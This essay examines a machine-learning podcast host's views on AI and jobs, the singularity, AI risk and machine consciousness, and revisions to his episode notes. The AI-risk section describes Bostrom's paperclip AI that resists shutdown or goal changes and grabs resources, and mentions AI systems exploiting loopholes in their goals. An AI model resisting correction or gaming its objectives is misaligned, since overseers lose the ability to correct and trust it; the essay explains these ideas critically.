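OCDevel revised all ten episodes on 13 November 2026 but left them under their original dates, the oldest from January 2021. On podcast apps that show only the original date, a listener could easily mistake MLA 026 for Renelle's view of video generators in July 2025. The earlier summary of that episode put Google's Veo first and called OpenAI's Sora the top tool for storytelling. The new summary has no single winner and no longer includes Sora. MLA 027 used to be about making a video from start to finish, and now covers voice, music and other media.

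Comparisons of AI tools go out of date within months, which is a good reason to replace them, but listeners then lose the record of what Renelle recommended at the time.

It's also unclear how much of the replaced material he wrote. He presumably wrote the 2021 version of MLA 014, which he had promised in the previous episode, but it's harder to tell whether he wrote the later ones. Some notes for the old theory episodes may not be his either. The current notes for MLG 006 call him "the host", and those for MLG 004 name PyTorch as the usual software, though he recommends its rival TensorFlow in the recording.

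### The episode on programming jobs

MLA 030 has changed the most visibly. The February version of its notes, Machine Learning Guide's *MLA 030 AI Job Displacement & ML Careers* (2026), reported good prospects for machine learning engineers, with 3.2 open jobs for every qualified candidate, but described entry-level hiring as "collapsing". The notes had no AI notice, though they advertised a way to hear AI-generated text in Renelle's voice. They covered illustrators in China and construction workers in the United States as well as programmers, and recommended skills such as running models in production and testing them for false answers.

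An undated version, which OCDevel numbered MLA 004, was even more alarming. It described AI as eliminating entry-level jobs and artists as having suffered a "bloodbath".

OCDevel's *MLA 030 AI and Programming Jobs in 2026* (2026), the November revision, is calmer and mostly covers software. It gives American unemployment as 4.1% and reports that adverts for software jobs had risen 24% in a year, though they were still 19% below their pre-pandemic level. Most of that growth was in senior jobs, and only 4.5% of software adverts in early 2026 were for entry-level ones. The script still warns beginners, but it describes a narrower way into the field, whereas the February notes described a collapse.

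The revision also presents evidence more carefully. The February notes said that jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had "declined 13 to 16%". The November script explains that the figure, now 19%, compares these workers with people of the same age in less exposed jobs. It adds that the Stanford researchers don't claim AI caused the gap.

Some figures changed quickly. In the version that Machine Learning Guide carried in October, software adverts were "still drifting down", and the best AI agent could complete about 4% of a set of real freelance projects. In November, adverts were recovering and the best agent completed about 41%. New models may explain much of that jump, or the October figure may already have been old. Either way, advice based on such figures can go out of date before many people hear it.

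Renelle is responsible for the episode, since he built the tool that wrote it and published the result in his own voice, but this is weak evidence that he agrees with any particular sentence. The outlook improved between February and November, which could mean that he changed his mind or just that Gnothi used newer data. He also has a commercial interest in the episode, since the script describes it as a demonstration of Gnothi and ends by recommending Gnothi's courses.

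The best way to judge whether a view in the script is Renelle's is to check whether he has expressed it himself. The November script's advice to students is to learn the fundamentals first, because "you can't check work you don't understand." Renelle also insisted on fundamentals in 2017, when recommending somebody else's course, so we can reasonably take that as his view. The script's advice to early-career programmers is to specialise in checking code written by AI, which is safer to attribute to Gnothi unless Renelle has made the same case elsewhere.

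## Renelle's views on automation, machine consciousness and AI risk

Renelle discussed automation, machine consciousness and AI risk in two episodes from the podcast's first months. He covered all three subjects in OCDevel's *MLG 003 Inspiration* (10 February 2017), which he called "a lot of fun and a lot of fluff". He spent more than an hour on whether a machine could be conscious in OCDevel's *MLG 016 Consciousness* (21 May 2017). Much of both episodes summarizes other people's ideas, with his own opinions added as asides, so it's easy to credit him with views he was only describing.

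He also discussed machine learning on Ruby Rogues that July and on JavaScript Jabber in September. JavaScript Jabber's notes list "economic automation" and the question of whether machine learning will replace programming jobs. They link to The Grid and Wix, two website builders he had used as examples in February. The notes give only the questions, so the two episodes are much better evidence of what he thought.

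### Jobs and who gains from automation

Renelle was sure that automation was coming. He called AI "the most important thing happening in the world right now" and said nobody disagreed that it would change the economy. In May he added that becoming an "automation engineer" was a wise career choice. He was less definite about whether the change would be good for people. He credited the hopeful case to "the optimists", though he said "hopefully" when he described it and spent little time on the alternative. The case has three premises:

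1. AI can do any intellectual task, including skilled work such as reading X-rays, designing websites and composing music.
2. Earlier economic revolutions destroyed jobs but created new ones. Google Flights replaced travel agents, for example, while the internet created web developers.
3. The money that automation saves has to go to people, because robots have no use for it.

The first premise has held up well. According to the podcast's current notes on Apple Podcasts, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, now gives more than half a million paid driverless rides a week in 15 US metropolitan areas. The Grid and the Wix tool that Renelle mentioned are gone, but chatbots and coding agents now build websites. He also mentioned a BBC calculator that rated nursing as safe, since a nurse's movements are hard to predict. That limits robots more than AI, so it doesn't count against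 the premise.

However, the first premise weakens the second. The internet created work for web developers because it couldn't build websites by itself. If AI can do any intellectual task, it can also do any new intellectual job. The new jobs for people would have to be physical, or ones where customers want a human or a human is still cheaper. Some jobs like that will surely exist, but we can't infer how many from the history of travel agents.

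Renelle defended the third premise with a joke about robot chief executives pointing at graphs and having beers after work. The money wouldn't go to them, he said, so "it's gonna go to us". His argument leaves out the people who own the robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that American workers received 53.0% of business output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.1%, while hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation.

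Workers gained, but only about half as fast as productivity grew. AI may have little to do with this gap, since the labour share has been falling for decades. GDN Online, a news site, lists weaker unions and the move of factory jobs overseas among the causes, and AI only as a possible recent one. The figure is still a problem for the third premise because it shows that savings don't automatically reach people as wages, though they could do so through lower prices, shares in companies, or taxes that pay for public benefits.

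Renelle mentioned one of these, universal basic income, which he described as the government giving everyone roughly the minimum wage. According to the podcast's notes, no country pays one nationally, and people who received $1,000 a month in an American study by OpenResearch worked 1.3 fewer hours a week than a control group. That result offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that people would stop working, but a government would still have to collect the money from whoever automation had made rich.

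### The singularity and seed AI

The singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress becomes too fast to follow. Renelle asked listeners to imagine pushing a toy car along a curve that keeps getting steeper, until the front bumper seems to hit a wall. He correctly said in February that you can't find this point by zooming in. An exponential curve grows by the same factor in each equal period, so its shape over each period is the same once you rescale it. In May he described a "hard elbow" where the curve shoots up towards an asymptote, a vertical line that it approaches but never reaches. An exponential curve has no such line, because however steep it gets, its value is finite on every date.

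For progress to become infinite on a particular date, the doublings have to come faster and faster. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an example that he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs as capable as humans take over the design work. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total time is:

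2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On paper, speed passes every limit within four years. Physics would stop this somewhere, as Chalmers says, but perhaps only far beyond human ability.

Chalmers thinks the core idea is older and was set out by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. The argument doesn't require infinite speed, but it does assume that intelligence can be compared between systems and that nothing gets in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop.

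Renelle retold Good's story as "seed AI." In his version, people give a general AI two goals, to improve their lives and to build a better version of itself. Each "child" inherits both goals and its parent's knowledge. Since machines don't need 25 years to grow up, progress would spiral out of control. In May he refused to say whether he believed in the singularity, joking that he was saving his credibility for the part on consciousness.

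Renelle described a theory that self-identity is a running simulation of how others see you, which you use to correct your behaviour and get on with people. He thought this sounded like seed AI, and said that building self-identity into machine learning would be the moment when "everything begins".

The self-identity Renelle described is different from seed AI. I. J. Good's argument depends on skill at designing machines, and having a model of yourself doesn't give you that skill. Humans have a rich sense of self but can't redesign their own brains. A machine with this self-identity might become charming and still be hopeless at writing learning algorithms, while another could design an excellent successor without representing itself at all. A self-model could still help, since an AI that knew its own weaknesses might well improve faster.

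### The paperclip example

Renelle introduced AI risk as "evil killer robots" but then gave an example of an AI that does harm without evil intent. A paperclip company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible but doesn't tell it to spare the Earth, so the AI uses up the planet's resources. Renelle concluded that people should be careful what they wish for, because they may not be able to list every constraint.

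The example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best human minds in practically every field. The AI turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal.

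Renelle named Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates as people who had become worried about AI risk, then said, "I don't think that there's warrant for such a scare". He gave no reason and told listeners to read the books and decide for themselves.

Bostrom (2012) gives reasons for the worry in *The Superintelligent Will*, which argues for two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If intelligence means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, then a very intelligent system can use that skill to make paperclips. It may know that people would hate the result, but knowing this wouldn't make it care.

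The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that many different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can make more of them with more matter and energy, and will make fewer if someone switches it off or changes its goal. So it has a reason to gather resources and protect itself, though nobody asked it to and it isn't hostile to humans. The same would be true if its goal were to calculate the digits of pi.

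Asking for a fixed number is an obvious fix, but it may not limit the resources an AI uses. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and keep checking. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking doesn't set back the AI's goal in any way, it has no reason to stop.

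Renelle could have found objections in Bostrom's qualifications. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and a possible mind may still be unlikely to be built. Bostrom also grants that an AI without cheap technology, or with equally powerful rivals, may not find it worthwhile to grab more resources. I think the best argument for Renelle's side is that people would probably see the problem in weaker systems first and correct it, though this depends on people noticing in time and being willing to slow down. Renelle didn't argue that the danger was far off either, which would have been reasonable in 2017, and he had just described a spiral of self-improvement that would leave little time for corrections.

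Taking the example seriously doesn't commit anyone to stopping research, either. In 2003, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people developed superintelligence as soon as possible, but with great care, because it could help with other dangers.

The worry has since spread well beyond the celebrities Renelle named. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it too. The one-sentence statement contains no more argument than Renelle's remark, but it shows that people who know the technology well take the risk seriously. Researchers have also documented many AI systems that exploit loopholes in the goals people give them,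 a small-scale version of the paperclip problem.

The November 2026 notes to episode 3 mention the 2023 statement and add, "The host doesn't think the scare is warranted." This sentence probably summarises the 2017 recording, since that is what the notes are for, but it could also mean that Renelle looked at the question again and kept his view.

### Renelle's opinions on consciousness

Renelle said in May 2017 that consciousness first drew him to machine learning. On My JavaScript Story, he seems to have described being bored with web development. That boredom would explain why he left the field, and his interest in consciousness would explain why he chose machine learning over another one.

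Renelle promised to stay neutral and "present a lay of the land", but he soon began giving his own opinions. His main one was that awareness, meaning subjective experience, is the core of consciousness and perhaps all of it. When a dog barks, hairs in your ear move and neurons fire, but you also hear the bark. Renelle described this as "the lights are on". He thought dogs were conscious even if they had no sense of self, which seems right if experience is what counts.

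He also said that all cognitive scientists agreed awareness was essential, but they don't, at least in his sense of the word. Daniel Dennett, whose book *Consciousness Explained* Renelle was reading that February, argued that once we have explained everything the brain does, including why people insist that there is something more, there is no extra inner experience left to explain.

Using "awareness" for both taking in information and feeling something also makes the two too easy to confuse. In the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Chalmers*, Fridman describes the hard problem of consciousness as the question of why a feeling accompanies our awareness of sensory information. Awareness here means taking in the information, and the feeling is separate. A self-driving car is aware of a pedestrian in this sense, but Renelle wanted to ask whether it feels anything.

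Renelle found it compelling that consciousness might simply be what intelligence is like from the inside, which would make humans more conscious than snails because they are more intelligent. But human brains do a lot of intelligent work without any experience of it. For example, some people with damage to the visual cortex can point accurately at objects they say they can't see, which shouldn't happen if processing and experience were the same thing.

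Renelle wondered whether word2vec, a program that turns words into vectors, might experience understanding. He was impressed by its word arithmetic but misstated the sum. The correct version is king − man + woman, which gives a vector close to the one for queen. This works because words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, which reflects how people write and is not evidence of experience.

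Renelle didn't think emotion was part of consciousness. He called it a reinforcement learning mechanism that evolution produced to make us seek what helped our ancestors survive and avoid what didn't, with joy as the reward and pain as the punishment.

That may explain well what emotions are for, but it doesn't show that they are nothing more. Pain teaches us to avoid hot stoves, but it also hurts, and the hurting is a very clear case of consciousness by Renelle's definition. His view is easier to defend if he meant only that a mind could be aware without emotions, as a machine might be. Some neuroscientists reject even this, because they think consciousness began with feelings such as hunger and pain, through which an animal senses the state of its body.

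Renelle argued that we don't have free will because our brains obey the laws of physics, and that determinism therefore can't be what separates us from computers. He left out compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if physics determines it, as long as it comes from the person's own reasons. Dennett was one of its best-known defenders. Renelle's conclusion also holds under compatibilism, because if determinism doesn't rule out free choice in people, it doesn't rule it out in machines.

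### Mistakes about the theories

Renelle's summaries of other people's theories contain some errors that would mislead a beginner.

Renelle said that according to the computational theory of mind, a calculator might experience a flash of awareness when it adds one and one. The theory is that thinking is a kind of computation, which doesn't mean that every computation is a kind of thinking. Renelle reached his idea by noting that humans, dogs and snails all process information. They also all have living cells and a shared ancestry, so we can't assume that information processing alone makes them conscious.

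Chalmers's far more demanding view is that a system would share the important inner aspects of our minds if it duplicated both our behaviour and our internal computational structure. A calculator duplicates neither. The idea of an aware calculator is closer to panpsychism, which the philosopher Philip Goff describes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Philip Goff* as the view that consciousness is a fundamental feature found throughout the physical world.

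Integrated information theory came out even further from the original. Renelle said that on this theory awareness comes from accuracy. An untrained model is like static on a television, with high entropy, and as training makes it more accurate, its entropy falls and its awareness grows. But entropy measures uncertainty. If a model gives probabilities *p* to the possible answers, the entropy of its guess is:

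*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A guess of 50% cat and 50% human has an entropy of 1 bit. A guess of 99% cat and 1% human has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, even if the picture shows a human, so a model can have low entropy and be wrong every time.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed the theory in 2004. It is about how far a system works as a whole. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), is roughly what you lose when you divide the system at its weakest point and treat the parts as separate. A camera sensor with a million light detectors has a Φ of zero, however sharp the picture, because each detector works alone and both halves of the sensor would work as before if you cut it in two. A neural network whose signals run only forward, from input to output, also has a Φ of zero, even if it is trained to perfect accuracy, because its later layers never affect the earlier ones.

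Renelle presented the Turing test as a rule that a machine is conscious if it can convince you that it is. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing discussed consciousness as an objection to his test and replied that we didn't need to solve the mysteries of consciousness first.

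The podcast's notes now say that the test measures "intelligent behavior, not consciousness". They also report that in a 2025 experiment, judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to act like a person, as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. By Renelle's rule, this would be a strong reason to call GPT-4.5 conscious, though the judges only had to decide who was human.

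Renelle used the same rule, "if it walks like a duck", to explain functionalism. The rule is closer to behaviourism, which looks only at what a system does. Functionalists also consider what goes on inside. They define a mental state such as pain by what causes it, what it causes, and how it affects other mental states, regardless of whether it occurs in neurons or chips.

The difference matters for the Chinese room, John Searle's argument against conscious computers, which Renelle told at length. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, looks up Chinese questions in a rule book and passes out the right answers. He understands nothing, so Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for understanding. Renelle gave the usual reply, that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. But in Renelle's version the book only matches questions with answers. A list of ready-made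 answers isn't organised anything like a mind, so a functionalist could agree with Searle about that room and still think that a better program would understand.

### Whether engineers will solve the mystery

Near the end of the May episode, Renelle recalled a debate in which someone argued that science can never study consciousness because it is like a camera that can film everything in the room except itself. Someone replied, "Unless you have a mirror." Renelle said that AI engineers would build the mirror and that "we're going to make a mind."

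The strongest objection is the hard problem of consciousness, which Renelle had explained earlier in the same episode. Suppose engineers build a machine that talks about its feelings as convincingly as any person. Even if they can read every number inside it and trace how it produces each word, they wouldn't know whether it feels anything, or why that processing should come with a feeling when other processing doesn't. Renelle had already accepted that we can't prove a machine feels anything: "How do we prove that a machine is conscious? We just can't."

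Unlike neuroscientists studying a human brain, engineers can copy an artificial mind, remove a part, run it again and see what changes. This could help explain attention, memory, and why a system describes itself as conscious. Chalmers calls these the "easy" problems, meaning only that we can see what kind of explanation would work. Renelle called them the "soft" ones and said they were the things we already know, but many are still unsolved.

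It is hard to judge whether a language model is conscious from what it says. Much of the writing it learns from is about feelings, so it would probably talk about having an inner life whether or not it had one.
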